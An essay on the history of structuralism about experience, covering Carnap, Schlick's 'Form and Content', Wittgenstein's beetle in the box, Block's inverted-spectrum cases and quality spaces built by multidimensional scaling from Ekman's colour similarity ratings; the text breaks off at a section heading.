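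Carnap could not rely on people's experiences of physical things having the same structure. I see my own body from a different position than you do, so our structural descriptions of it would differ. Carnap matched the two descriptions by requiring things to have the same relations in space and time in your world as in mine. In *Ways of the Scientific World-Conception* (2024), edited by Damböck, Friedl and Höfer, Thomas Uebel follows Alan Richardson in pointing out that Carnap took the mathematical physics needed for this step ready-made and did not construct it from anyone's experience. Uebel concludes that Carnap can't get the objectivity he promises in the *Aufbau* from a single person's experience. If Uebel is right, people agree about bodies because they share a system of measurement, which is closer to Frege's account of how we talk about snow than to Carnap's official one.

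### Founded relations

Carnap's system still contained one basic term from outside logic, *recollection of similarity*. It holds between two experiences when the person remembers the earlier one as similar in some respect to the later one. Since a purely structural statement cannot name any relation, Carnap tried to eliminate the term in sections 153 to 155, which he told readers they could skip. He proposed to define it as the relation that makes an advanced theorem of the system true, such as the theorem that colours vary in three dimensions.

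Carnap saw that this was not enough. In the first row of the table, the similar pairs were 1–2 and 2–3. If we exchange 2 and 3 throughout, we get the pairs 1–3 and 2–3, and quasi-analysis produces the groups {1, 3} and {2, 3}. There are still two "qualities", and exactly one experience still has both. But experience 1 was of red and experience 3 of green, so the members of the first group have no colour in common. Rearranging the experiences in the whole system has the same effect and leaves every theorem true. This is Newman's objection applied to experience.

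Carnap replied by excluding artificial relations like this one. He restricted the definition to *founded* relations, which correspond to "natural" relations that we can experience. A person can notice what two experiences that include red have in common, but the pairs in a scrambled list generally have no such common feature. He could not define "founded", so he proposed to treat it as a basic term of logic, arguing that it applies to every subject matter, as "all" does. He admitted that this left a problem unsolved.

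A term can apply to every subject matter without being logical, as "interesting" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a stricter test, which Alfred Tarski proposed later. On this test, a term is logical only if rearranging the items never changes whether it applies. "Symmetrical" passes, because exchanging experiences never makes a symmetrical relation unsymmetrical. "Founded" fails, because exchanging experiences 2 and 3 turned a founded relation into an unfounded one. Carnap introduced "founded" to distinguish between relations that have the same structure, which no structural term can do. Fraser MacBride has tried to make Carnap's view of the term plausible from within the *Aufbau*, but he would have to reject Tarski's test to do so.

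Even if we grant Carnap the term "founded", he needs exactly one founded relation to satisfy his theorem. But remembering two experiences as *very* similar also seems to be a relation we can experience, and Carnap did not rule out that it, too, orders the colours in three dimensions.

Carnap could have kept recollection of similarity as an undefined term and described the rest of experience in terms of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this more modest project intact, because the same descriptions could still fit many people whose experiences differ. But each person would have to learn from their own experience what similarity between experiences is, and then assume that others mean the same relation. Carnap would then be in the same position as Poincaré, whom he had criticised for stopping at relations.

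## Schlick on content that cannot be expressed, 1918–1936

Carnap left the material side of experience out of science. Moritz Schlick went further and argued that nobody can express it at all, even in poetry or a private diary. In 1924 he founded the Vienna Circle, a discussion group of philosophers, mathematicians and social scientists that Carnap later joined. Schlick set out his view most fully in *Form and Content*, three lectures he gave in London in November 1932.

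### From acquaintance to the inexpressible

Schlick thought from early on that to know something is to recognise it as something else. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man sees a shape in the distance. As it comes closer, he recognises it as an animal, then as a dog, then as his dog Fritz. Knowledge therefore involves two terms, the thing and what one recognises it as. Someone who merely has an experience has only one term, so he is acquainted with something but does not yet know anything.

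In *General Theory of Knowledge* (1918, second edition 1925), Schlick wrote that nobody can learn what blue or pleasure is from a definition; one has to see something blue or feel pleasure. But he did not conclude that people can't communicate such qualities. He took it for granted that when someone else looks at a cloudless sky, they experience something very like one's own blue. He said that in a concert hall each sensation of a tone exists in as many similar copies as there are listeners. He admitted that there was no strict proof of this. His position was close to that of Locke, who also thought that different people's ideas were probably alike.

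Schlick gave up this position in his 1926 essay "Erleben, Erkennen, Metaphysik" ("Experience, Cognition, Metaphysics"). He asked whether the red I experience is the same colour as the red another person experiences. He wrote that no conceivable method could decide this, so the question has no meaning that anybody can state. According to the editors of his collected works, he also said for the first time in this essay that the contents of experience are inexpressible.

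The editors point to another change, in Schlick's use of *implicit definition*, Hilbert's method of defining terms by axioms alone. In the earlier book he used it to make concepts exact, because mental images are blurred. In 1926 he also used it to explain how people can share knowledge even though they cannot share the qualities of their experiences. Carnap objected in 1927 that such axioms do not define concepts, because they contain only variables, which stand for anything that satisfies the axioms. Schlick seems to have accepted this, and by 1932 he was asking how people get from an empty framework of variables to statements about the world.

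### How a sentence can say something new

Schlick began the London lectures by asking how language can express new facts. He thought that bees and ants have only a fixed stock of signals, each standing for one situation, such as the presence of honey, so they cannot report anything for which they have no signal. But anyone who understands "The ring is lying on the book" also understands, on first hearing, "The book is lying on the ring", which has the same words in a different order.

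Schlick concluded that a sentence expresses a fact by having the same structure as the fact, whatever the sentence is made of. If we agreed that each position of a chair in a room stood for a letter, we could express all of Shakespeare's plays by moving the chair about. Like Russell, he used "structure" to mean a system of relations considered only for their logical properties.

This explains why we can understand new sentences, but not why they should convey only structure. "The cup is standing on the shelf" has the same structure as "The ring is lying on the book" but a different meaning. The difference comes from the individual words, which Schlick agreed stand for things by convention. He called this *representation*, as opposed to expression. He therefore still needed to explain why the word "green" cannot stand for the content of an experience and so bring that content into the sentence.

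### The green leaf and the word "now"

Schlick asked his audience to imagine a green leaf on his desk. He could say that its colour was yellowish, more bluish than the green of the blotting paper, and darker than a green he had seen the day before. All such remarks place the colour among other colours. Schlick named what occupies this place "content", but he thought that nobody could say what it is.

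Schlick distinguished *external* relations, which things might not have had, from *internal* relations, which their terms could not exist without. The leaf might have been on the floor, and the blotting paper might have been dyed red, so these relations are external. But green lies between yellow and blue, and Schlick thought that no colour without this place could be green. He held that, strictly speaking, sentences state only external relations. Internal relations show themselves in which sentences make sense. For example, "this triangular is darker than that one" is nonsense. He took the idea of showing what one cannot state from the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) by the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. However, Wittgenstein had applied it to logical form, and the editors think that he did not regard the contents of experience as inexpressible.

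Schlick's remarks about green are weaker than the individuation claim they resemble. If green lies between yellow and blue by its nature, it doesn't follow that it is green *because* it lies there, or that anything else in the same place would have to be green.

For Schlick, the clearest example of inexpressible content was colour, which we cannot explain to a person born blind. He said that everyone knows this beforehand, rather than concluding it from failed attempts. Similarly, we can't explain joy to someone who has never felt it. In the second lecture he described joy as the emotion that makes him smile, dance, be kind to others and forget his sorrows, but he counted all of these as formal properties, which somebody who had never been joyful could memorise.

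An odder example is the word "now", which Schlick called "pure content". According to him, all moments have the same logical structure, so we can describe which events come earlier and which later, but no description singles out the present moment. This has some force, since a row of identical moments resembles the evenly spaced tones, where structure alone does not distinguish the two ends. But events do distinguish moments from one another. If a timetable of somebody's day has exactly one entry for a boiling kettle, a reader in another room could identify that moment by its place in the timetable and still wonder whether the kettle is boiling now.

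The reader does not know his own position in the series, and knowing it need not involve any felt quality. "Here" works in the same way, because a map that shows every street does not show a lost visitor where he is. People also communicate well with both words when they share a time or a place. The example shows that descriptions have limits, but it gives little support to the idea that colours have an inexpressible content.

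### Pictures and samples

Schlick also gave a general argument that compared expression to making a picture. A picture repeats the structure of the original in a different material. If it repeated the material as well, it would be the original again, or a duplicate. So a picture always lacks something the original has, and this is the content. If there were no inexpressible content, Schlick said, we could keep improving a picture until it became identical with the thing it depicts.

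That last step does not follow, because a thing and a perfect copy of it need not differ in content. Two prints from one negative may have the same structure and the same kind of paper and ink, yet they are still two prints, distinguished only by where they are.

Schlick then contrasted expression with *transportation*, meaning handing over the thing itself. If he could take the green out of his own consciousness and put it into somebody else's, that person would have the green itself and not an expression of it. Language only expresses things, so it does not move content from one consciousness to another. He added that, strictly speaking, nothing is ever transported, since even a body moving through space is only a series of events with roughly the same structure.

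Poincaré had derived his claim from the fact that we have no access to other people's minds. Schlick's argument does not depend on this, and he applied it to messages a person leaves for himself. He supposed that a disease had destroyed his ability to remember or imagine green but not his eyesight. He could still learn from his notebook that a leaf was darker than the wallpaper, but no words in it could convey what the green had looked like.

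Schlick conceded that if he had painted a matching patch of green in the notebook, the patch would have given him the colour, which no description could do. But he denied that it would communicate content. The patch is useful only insofar as it is the same colour as the leaf, and he counted sameness as structural. He regarded the patch as another symbol, less reliable than a wavelength because its colour might have changed in the meantime.

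This reply is hard to accept. Although the statement that the patch matches the leaf concerns a relation, the man wanted to know what the leaf looked like, and he finds out by looking at the patch. If the word "communicate" is used only for what descriptions do, the communication claim is much weaker than it sounds, because it allows people to convey the look of a colour by sending each other a sample of it.

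Schlick treated poetry similarly. He said that a poet who makes us cry over King Lear produces an emotion in us without communicating one. The poet can check only our tears, from which he may infer that we feel something with the same structure as his own grief. Likewise, the sound of the word "green" may call up a colour in the listener's mind when naming the corresponding wavelength would not, although Schlick thought that the two expressions had the same meaning.

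### Two people looking at one leaf

Philosophers usually reasoned that two people probably see slightly different colours, because their eyes and nerves are never exactly alike, but that their bodies are similar enough to make the colours they see similar too. When pressed, they admitted that one person might see green where the other saw red without anybody finding out. Schlick had held something like this view in 1925. In London he said that the reasoning was valid only if "colour" referred to structure.

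Schlick used colour blindness to explain why. Tests for it show only that the person's system of colours is less complicated, with fewer internal relations, which is a difference in structure. He thought that comparing two people's colours could never establish anything else.

According to Schlick, if two people's colours have the same structure, there is no further question whether their contents match. When scientists observe the same spectral line, he wrote, we cannot say that they have the same content, and "we cannot say that they have not". He thought both statements were meaningless, so more information would not help us decide between them. Locke, Poincaré and Russell had all described exchanged colours as a possibility that nobody could detect, but Schlick, like Carnap, held that they had not described a possibility.

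Schlick held that to understand a sentence is to know how one could test whether it is true, and that we can test only structure. He concluded that a sentence containing a word meant to stand for content cannot be understood and so has no meaning. This is also why "green" cannot stand for a content.

Schlick's argument now depends on the premise about testing, and the editors agree that only those who accept this premise will find the argument plausible. The comparison with pictures cannot replace the premise. A portrait of a man is not the man, but we can still ask whether he looks like his brother. Similarly, a description of my green may not be my green, but we can still meaningfully ask whether my green is like yours.

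### Filling the frame

If sentences convey only structure, Newman's objection also applies to Schlick's theory. Schlick did not mention Newman, but he discussed a similar difficulty in the second lecture. Physicists use the same wave equation for sound and radio waves. By itself, the equation is an empty frame, which scientists connect with the world through observation. Each observer fills the frame with their own content.

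It follows that people can use quite different contents to understand the same statement. Schlick thought that a deaf and blind scientist with suitable training could understand the report "the blue line coincides with the black mark" by imagining something tactile with the same structure. In a revised version of the first lecture, he added that a description of green tells a blind man as much as it tells a sighted one. The blind man can learn the order of the colours from a *double cone*, two cones joined at their bases, in which each point represents a shade and neighbouring points represent similar shades. He fills in this order with positions he can feel, whereas a sighted person fills it in with colours.

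Schlick said that if other people always find content with the same structure as ours, this simply means that we all live in the same world. But Newman's theorem guarantees that they will find some relation with that structure, so long as they have enough items to arrange. Their agreement is informative only if they look for a particular relation, such as the one they have learned to call "darker than". By Schlick's definition, content is what distinguishes that relation from others with the same structure. So a hearer needs content to understand a sentence about the relation, although Schlick said that content stays entirely outside our language.

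He came close to admitting a related point in the first lecture. His example was the series

oo ox xx

which we can read as three groups of two, going by the spaces, or as two groups of three, going by the shapes. He concluded that things have a logical structure only relative to an interpretation. Even number, which he considered the most striking example of something we can communicate, depends on one. Suppose that we touch a strange creature ten times and that each touch gives it two sensations. It has been told "ten" only if it counts the pairs. Schlick was confident that after a few attempts it would.

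### Is the thesis a tautology?

Schlick expected some listeners to ask for a proof that content cannot be expressed. He replied that none was needed, because the statement was "a mere tautology" that followed from what he meant by "content" and "expression". He said that to speak of expressing content is a contradiction, like speaking of making music without sounds.

If "content" means whatever a description leaves out, Schlick's claim that content cannot be expressed is true by definition. But the definition doesn't settle whether a description leaves anything out. Someone who holds the ontological claim could accept Schlick's definition and add that a complete description of the structure of experience leaves nothing out.

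If "content" instead means what it is like to see green, then content certainly exists, but we need an argument, not just a definition, to show that descriptions leave it out. In his examples, as in Russell's example of the blind man, Schlick assumes that what the person is missing is not structural. He used the examples to show his audience what he meant by content, and then treated the thesis as though he had defined content as the part that nobody can express.

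A definition of "expression" also cannot explain anything about experience in particular. By Schlick's definitions, the wood of a chair is as inexpressible as the green of a leaf, because a description of a chair is not a chair. A principle that applies equally to both cannot explain why chairs seem easy to describe and the look of green does not.

Schlick did not see the thesis as a discovery about experience, and he told his audience not to regret it. He said there was only one world, which we enjoy all the time and know insofar as we can express its order, and no separate realm of content beyond our reach. His main targets were metaphysicians such as Henri Bergson, who claimed that intuition provides a deeper kind of knowledge than science. Schlick replied that a man lost in contemplation of the blue sky knows nothing about it until he recognises the colour as blue.

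This makes Schlick's claim about knowledge broader than any discussed so far. Russell thought that each person knows the qualities of his own percepts. Schlick thought that each person is acquainted with these qualities but that acquaintance isn't knowledge, so even the person having the experience knows only its structure. The dispute is partly about the word "knowledge", because Schlick agreed that a sighted man has something that a blind man lacks.

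### Criticism in the Vienna Circle and Schlick's revisions

Schlick admitted in the first lecture that he had broken his own rule by using the word "content" to stand for content, which made the sentences containing it meaningless. He said he meant them to change how his listeners thought, not to communicate anything. But if those sentences are meaningless, the thesis that content cannot be expressed can't be a tautology either. In the third lecture he gave "all planets move around the sun" as an example of a tautology, if a planet is defined as a celestial body that does so. That sentence is true by definition only because the word "planet" has a meaning.

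The British philosopher Susan Stebbing, whom Schlick met in London, soon asked how his thesis could be reconciled with his criterion of meaning. He complained in a letter that her article was full of misunderstandings, but this question would have been difficult to answer. He had said, "We do not deny content, we deny its communicability", and by his own criterion it is unclear what he meant by the content he did not deny.

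At the end of 1932, Carnap wrote that the concept "unsayable" was empty and that one could talk about everything. In section 81 of *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), he warned that sentences containing words like "inexpressible" were especially dangerous and listed several he considered faulty. The editors think that some of these were unmistakably aimed at Schlick, including one claiming that experience has a structure we can put into words and also a content that we cannot, although we know it very well. Carnap tested philosophical sentences by translating them into sentences explicitly about words. For example, "the unutterable experience blue" implies that no word designates the experience that "blue" designates. Translated, this becomes the contradiction that "blue", a word for an experience, is not a word for an experience.

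Carnap admitted that his translations probably did not capture what the authors had meant, and this one does not quite capture what Schlick meant. Schlick allowed that we can name content and denied only that naming it says anything about it. But he also held that a sentence is meaningless if one of its words stands for content. It is hard to see how a word that can't occur in any meaningful sentence could name anything, so Carnap's objection still succeeds.

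The sociologist Otto Neurath objected on similar grounds. He had already criticised the end of the *Tractatus*, where Wittgenstein says we must be silent about what we cannot speak of. Neurath said that people who wanted to avoid metaphysics should be silent, but not "about something". The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, who attended the Circle's meetings in the winter of 1932–33, remembered Schlick and Neurath arguing intensively about form and content.

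Schlick himself had doubts about the doctrine. Herbert Feigl, a former student, recalled conversations in 1932 and 1935 in which he had suggested that it might be flawed. By June 1933 Schlick was dissatisfied with his manuscript, and he rewrote the first lecture twice. He kept the contrast between expression and transportation but now called this way of speaking misleading. In January 1935 he wrote that he would probably not publish the book, because its whole plan no longer fitted his views. The editors think the criticism may have contributed to this decision, along with the rapid changes in Wittgenstein's ideas, which Schlick followed closely.

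In a 1935 article on psychological and physical concepts, Schlick accepted that a person could have a language that only he could use, and so gave up the view that all knowledge must be communicable to other people. He also imagined a world in which the qualities of people's experiences had no regular connection with their behaviour. If such a world is possible, it is only a fact of experience that joy makes us smile and dance, and we should be able to recognise joy without any of the effects he listed in 1932.

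In that article and in "Meaning and Verification" (1936), he described conceivable circumstances in which we would have access to the content of another person's experience. Friedrich Waismann, who edited his papers, commented that the distinction between what we can and cannot communicate had therefore lost its original sense. These circumstances also undermine what Schlick had said about the two people looking at the leaf. If we can conceive of a way to compare the contents of their experiences, then by his own criterion Locke's question of whether they see the same green is meaningful after all.

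Schlick never explicitly withdrew the distinction between form and content. In 1936 he still wrote that objective statements about the external world convey only its structure. He was murdered that year, and the London lectures appeared in print in 1938.

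## Wittgenstein's beetle in the box, 1934–1953

Schlick accepted that experience has content but denied that anybody could express it. Ludwig Wittgenstein came to think that the underlying mistake was to picture a word such as "pain" or "red" as the name of an object that only the speaker can inspect. He had once been drawn to something like this picture. According to Ometita's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Phenomenology* (2015), in 1929 he envisaged a "phenomenological language" for describing immediate experience, and found difficulties with it even while developing it. His later view appeared in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), two years after his death.

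### The argument of section 293

In *Philosophical Investigations*, section 293, Wittgenstein answers someone who says that he knows what pain is only from his own case. He imagines that everyone has a box with something in it, which they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only by looking at his own. The boxes might all hold different things, or things that constantly change. Wittgenstein says that if the word "beetle" still has a use in these people's language, they are not using it to name a thing, because a box might even be empty. We can "divide through" by whatever is in the box, as we cancel a common factor in an equation.

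The argument has four steps:

1. People share a use for the word "beetle".
2. The contents of the boxes could differ, change or be missing without affecting that use.
3. Whatever could differ, change or be missing without affecting a word's use plays no part in its meaning.
4. So the contents of the boxes play no part in the meaning of "beetle".

Wittgenstein leaves the third step unstated. In his last sentence, he claims only that *if* we treat talk about sensations on the model of "object and designation", the object drops out as irrelevant. He doesn't conclude that pain plays no part in the meaning of "pain".

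Wittgenstein clearly meant his readers to conclude from this conditional that "pain" doesn't name a private object. If it did, the object would be irrelevant to the word, but pain seems highly relevant to the word "pain", since we fetch somebody an aspirin because his head hurts. A reader who is more certain that "pain" names a private object has to accept instead that the object is irrelevant to the word.

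### Giving oneself a definition

The third step is open to challenge. Suppose each child at a party has a sealed parcel and calls whatever is inside it "my present". The presents differ, and one parcel may be empty without anybody finding out. Yet "my present" still refers to what is in the parcel, and a child with an empty one is wrong to say that he has a present. The word "pain" might work the same way.

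Children know what it is for a parcel to contain something because they have seen parcels opened. But each speaker would have to give a sensation word its meaning by attending to something nobody else can observe. Wittgenstein intends his remarks on *private language* to show that this is impossible. In section 243 he describes such a language as one whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, so nobody else can understand it.

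In section 258 Wittgenstein imagines a man who keeps a diary of a sensation and writes "S" on each day that he has it. The man cannot define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation while writing the sign. This is supposed to settle which later sensations he should call "S". But his only test of whether he applies the sign correctly is whether it seems correct to him. Wittgenstein concludes that if whatever seems right to the man is right, we cannot talk about "right" here.

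An earlier version is in *Ms-149*, one of Wittgenstein's notebooks for his 1934–36 lectures on private experience. There the diarist's word is "red", and Wittgenstein writes that a private definition "is not binding". All that remains of the private language is that the diarist sometimes writes "red", with no justification. He can't appeal to recognising the colour, because we speak of recognising something only where we could be wrong about it. He can't even say that he means some colour or other that he sees, because he learned "colour" and "see" from other people.

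Wittgenstein applies this to colour in sections 272 and 273. If experience is private, he says, some people might have one visual impression of red and others a different one, though nobody could verify it. In *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum*, Stern points out that Wittgenstein does not endorse this possibility, which is only a consequence of the view he is examining. In section 273 Wittgenstein asks whether "red" means something known to everyone and also, for each person, something known only to that person. If the diary argument works, "red" has no such private meaning.

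A. J. Ayer replied in a 1954 symposium, "Can There Be a Private Language?". He imagined a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since infancy and invents words for the birds and then for his own sensations. The words for birds don't bear on the dispute, because Wittgenstein had already allowed in the notebook that a Robinson could use a language by himself, provided he behaved in ways that led us to say so.

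Ayer's better point is that every check ends with somebody recognising something. A traveller who checks his memory of a train time against the timetable has to recognise the printed figures, and if he asks a friend instead, he has to recognise her words. If every recognition needed a further test, he could never complete any test, so he has to trust some recognitions untested. Ayer sees no reason to allow this for printed figures but not for sensations.

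This shows that the lack of a further check does not by itself make a judgement empty. The two cases still differ, because the timetable can conflict with the traveller's memory, whereas nothing can conflict with the diarist's impression. But this is partly because he records only one sensation. If S had always come after a tingling and before a cramp, and one day he wrote "S" without having either, he would have some reason to doubt the entry.

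### Three readings

The beetle example does not establish that private content doesn't exist, since a box that could be empty without affecting the use of a word may still have something in it. Some readers have nevertheless concluded that there is no private content, and one line in the notebook seems to support this reading. When an imagined critic asks whether he means that there is only the moaning and nothing behind it, Wittgenstein answers, "I am saying that there is nothing behind the moaning." But elsewhere in the same notes he calls it just as misleading to say that there is only a surface as to say that there is something below it. He also rejects the suggestion that toothache can be defined as behaviour, because we don't use the word that way.

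Others think that private content exists but plays no part in meaning. This reading resembles Schlick's position and makes the beetle an argument for the claim that only structure can be communicated. But it keeps the model of object and designation, which Wittgenstein wanted us to give up. Padilla Gálvez, in *Wittgenstein and Schlick*, notes that Schlick took designation to be the essence of knowledge. Anyone who keeps the model and says that private content exists has to explain what "private content" refers to. If the phrase works like "beetle", we would use it the same way even if every box were empty.

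On the third reading, it makes no sense to ask whether content differs between people. Stern quotes Philippa Foot, who wrote in 1982 that according to Wittgenstein "we merely think we understand the words" of the hypothesis. Sydney Shoemaker took Wittgenstein to be reducing the idea of private experience to absurdity. Stern thinks Shoemaker's reading concedes too much, since we can derive a contradiction only from an assumption we understand. That objection seems too strict, because Wittgenstein can provisionally use his opponent's words as the opponent understands them and show that they do not serve the opponent's purpose.

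A manuscript of 1937, translated by Stern, describes a case like the beetle in the box, except that others eventually see the private object. Everyone is born with a board of colour samples attached to them. As a child learns each colour word, he secretly writes it next to one of the samples. Later he looks at his board whenever he has to judge a colour, and he uses the words just as everybody else does, without any misunderstanding. Then we discover that he had written "red" next to a green sample. To the question of whether he had meant green all along, Wittgenstein replies that nobody had ever used the board as a criterion for what the man meant, and that we could just as well call it irrelevant.

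The third reading fits these passages best, though Wittgenstein described a case in which we would compare the contents of two people's experiences. Schlick had said in London that such comparisons are always meaningless.

### Block's innocuous and dangerous cases

In a case from Wittgenstein's notebook, a man says one day, puzzled, that he sees everything red as blue and vice versa, and remarks how cold the glowing coal looks and how warm the sky. Wittgenstein thought we would be inclined to say that the man saw red what we saw blue. We would also take him to mean by "red" and "blue" what we do, because he had always used the words as we had. Wittgenstein then imagined another man, who says that everything was exchanged for him *yesterday*. When we object that he called the coal red, he answers that he had exchanged the names too, and that it had all seemed ordinary. Wittgenstein left open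 what we would say about him.

The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Wittgenstein and Qualia* (2007), calls the first kind of case innocuous. In a dangerous case, two people use colour words equally well although the same things look different to them. Such a case is dangerous because it gives us an argument for qualia, which Block takes to be contents of experience that natural language cannot fully capture. If a tomato looks different to two people who are equally entitled to call it red, then "red" does not capture how it looks to either of them.

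Shoemaker had already argued that anyone who accepts the first kind of case should accept the second. Wittgenstein had also seen the problem. Later in his lecture notes, in a passage Stern quotes, he asked why, if such a thing can happen at all, it should not always be the case, and called this "a very serious situation".

Block tries to get from one case to the other by small steps. In Stern's summary, a person's colours are swapped at 18, perhaps because somebody crosses the wires in her visual system. She gradually learns to call tomatoes red again and even to think in those terms, but she remembers how they used to look. Then she develops amnesia, and by 60 she remembers nothing from before she was 50. She now behaves like anyone with normal colour vision, but Block says her colours are still swapped.

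John Canfield objected, as Stern reports, that Block treats colours as mental items from the start, as if each person had a thought bubble attached to her head. Ma (2021), in *The Inverted Spectrum, Qualia, and Wittgenstein's Grammatical Analysis*, also thinks that Block begs the question. The objection has some force, because Block needs something about the woman's experience to stay the same while she changes everything she says about it, and Wittgenstein doubted that we understand what this could be. But anyone who accepts that her colours were exchanged at 18 should say when this stopped being true. It is unlikely to have stopped when she developed amnesia, since forgetting how his grandmother's soup tasted doesn't seem to change how soup tastes to a man now.

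Wittgenstein suggests an answer to the more general worry in his notebook. If a body changes weight and we cannot explain why, we go on weighing things and assume that there is some cause. But if this happened all the time, weighing would lose its point. Likewise, it may make sense to say that somebody's colours are exchanged only as long as such cases are exceptions. Stern compares this to Descartes's observation that occasional errors of the senses do not give us reason to doubt everything we perceive.

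This is a good reply to someone who suggests that everybody's colours might differ. It does not help with Block's woman, because she is an exception and her doctors could have kept a record of the operation. But that record would also let us tell other people how her colours differ from theirs. If her case is possible, the word "red" leaves out something about her experience, but we can still say something about what it leaves out.

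Almagro Holgado (2017) describes Block as arguing that two people whose colour experiences are exchanged do not mean the same thing when they call an object red. Wittgenstein would have resisted this conclusion. The discovery of the green sample on the man's board was meant to weaken the inference.

### A beetle with parts

The people in Wittgenstein's example have a single word for whatever is in the box, and he doesn't mention any questions they could ask about it. Someone who uses colour words, by contrast, has to be able to say, for example, whether orange is more like red or more like green.

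Suppose each box contains three beetles, called A, B and C, and everyone says that B is more like A than like C. In one box the beetles might be 10, 11 and 13 millimetres long. In another they might all be the same length but differ in how dark they are. If people answer by looking, a box can no longer be empty, contain only one beetle, or contain three identical ones.

People might have learned the answer by heart instead of looking in their boxes. To test this, suppose somebody holds up a card that makes a new beetle appear in every box. If people who have never seen the card before agree on where the new beetle belongs among the others, they cannot be reciting, and something in each person has to vary along with the answers. Wittgenstein's division therefore leaves the structure in place and cancels whatever can differ between boxes while the relations stay the same, such as whether the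 beetles differ in length or in darkness. This looks like the claim that only the relational structure of experience can be communicated.

However, what varies need not be an experience. The man with the board wrote "red" beside a green sample and still picks out red things, so he isn't choosing them by matching them to the sample. He could do just as well with numbered blank squares, one for each colour word. Similarly, a person's eyes and brain might produce all the right answers about beetles even if the box were empty.

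Wittgenstein raised a different difficulty in the notebook by discussing a man who plays chess with himself entirely in private. Some experiences, such as feeling hot, would not count as playing. The defender of private chess says that the experiences must have "the multiplicity of the game of chess". Wittgenstein asked how the player knows that two experiences are different, or that the same one has come back. If he needs a further private experience to know this, we can ask the same question about that one. Wittgenstein thought that private chess seems intelligible only because we picture a man imagining a chessboard, and we can explain what he is imagining by pointing to a real one.

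The same applies to "more like". If each person gives these words their meaning by looking into his own box, then likeness is as private as the beetle. By Newman's theorem, any three things stand in some relation with the required pattern, so if the relation is private, the structural description excludes only boxes with too few beetles. Wittgenstein would not have granted even this limit on their number, since he asked why we should speak of one private experience behind a man's toothache and not of a hundred, if we don't know whether there is any. Checking S against his other sensations doesn't help the diarist, because he also has to recognise those sensations and their order.

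People learn to use "more like" from cloth, paint and faces, where others can correct them, rather than from private experience, and then apply it to how things look. Wittgenstein wrote that when we speak of an experience others don't know about, we do not originally mean "a shapeless nothing" but a variable with definite values. Someone may say that what he sees when he says "red" might be what others call yellow or blue, but he is not inclined to say that it might be what they call tepid. He still relies on the public system of colours, even while he supposes that his own place in it is private. Structuralists who locate the structure in private experience therefore need a relation of likeness that holds between experiences and that people can still learn to talk about together.

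## Defining sensory qualities by similarity, 1951 to the present

Psychologists show people pairs of coloured lights and ask how alike the two look, relying on a relation of likeness that people learn in public. From many such answers they construct a *quality space*, an arrangement of sensory qualities in which distance represents dissimilarity. Since 1951 several philosophers have used such orderings to say what distinguishes one quality from another, and some have defined each quality by its place in the ordering.

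### From judgments to distances

Researchers can build a quality space from matching, discrimination or similarity judgments. In a matching task, a person adjusts one light until it looks the same as another, and the two lights then share a point in the space. In a discrimination task, the experimenter looks for the smallest change the person notices. Gustav Fechner, who made this kind of research systematic in the nineteenth century, measured larger differences by adding up these small steps. He had to assume that every just noticeable difference is an equal change in sensation. Isaac (2013) points out in *Quantifying the Subjective* that this assumption was a convention no experiment could test.

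Measuring the steps is also exhausting. Isaac describes how W. D. Wright set out in 1941 to measure just noticeable differences across the whole range of colours, with himself and three students as observers. Wright found it such a strain to look for the smallest visible difference that he used somewhat larger steps instead and tried to keep them equal by eye. His steps grew during the first few weeks, and he reported only the measurements he made after his judgment had become stable.

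Similarity ratings avoid the adding up, because people say directly how alike two colours look, even if the colours are very different. A researcher converts the ratings into dissimilarities and then uses a computer method called *multidimensional scaling*. The program places one point for each colour, anywhere to begin with, and moves the points about to reduce the mismatch between distances and dissimilarities. A common measure of the mismatch is the sum, over all pairs of colours i and j, of

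(δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

where δᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of the two colours and dᵢⱼ the distance between their points. The program stops when no small move makes the sum smaller. The researcher tries this in one dimension, then in two, then in three, and keeps the lowest number beyond which the fit hardly improves.

For example, three greys fit on a line if the differences between pairs are 1, 2 and 3 units. Three smells that all differ equally from one another need two dimensions, where they can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth smell that differed just as much from each of the others would require a third dimension.

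### Ekman's fourteen colours

The Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman published a set of colour similarity ratings in 1954. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, 31 people rated every pair of 14 colours, with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres, on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). Dividing the average rating for each of the 91 pairs by 4 gives a number between 0 and 1.

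The violet at 434 nanometres had a similarity score of 0.86 with its neighbour at 445 but only 0.02 with the yellow at 584. Its score with the red at 674 was higher, at 0.16, even though red is farther away along the spectrum. The line of colours therefore has to bend so that its two ends come closer together.

Ekman analysed the ratings into five separate factors, roughly violet, blue, green, yellow and red. The American psychologist Roger Shepard found a much simpler structure in them. Shepard's *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962) presented a program that uses only the order of the similarities, such as the fact that violet is more like red than like yellow. The program looks for the smallest number of coordinates that can position the items so that more similar pairs are closer together.

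The order of the distances alone leaves little freedom to move a point, because 14 points in a plane have only 28 coordinates, and these have to put 91 distances in the right order. Shepard checked the method by distorting the distances in his own made-up arrangements and testing whether the program could recover the originals. With Ekman's colours, the method produced a curve in a plane that runs through the colours in the order of the spectrum and nearly closes. The curve is close to the hue circle that Newton drew in 1704, although nothing in the program specified a circle.

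Two dimensions fit Ekman's data very well. *Convergence of SMACOF* (2024), a mathematical study of a scaling program, converts each of his similarities s into the dissimilarity (1 − s)³, which makes violet and yellow 0.94 apart and violet and red 0.59. It reports that no arrangement, in any number of dimensions, fits these dissimilarities better than the best one in two. But it claims this only for this formula, which did not come from the 31 people's judgments.

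The ring isn't quite closed either. *The ecological collapse of color* (2026) applies a test for closed loops to Ekman's ratings and obtains a score of 0.13, which means the colours form an open horseshoe. A set of colours that includes the purples, which no single wavelength produces, scores 3.12 and forms a ring. So the shape depends partly on which colours the experimenter shows people.

### Goodman, Clark and Rosenthal

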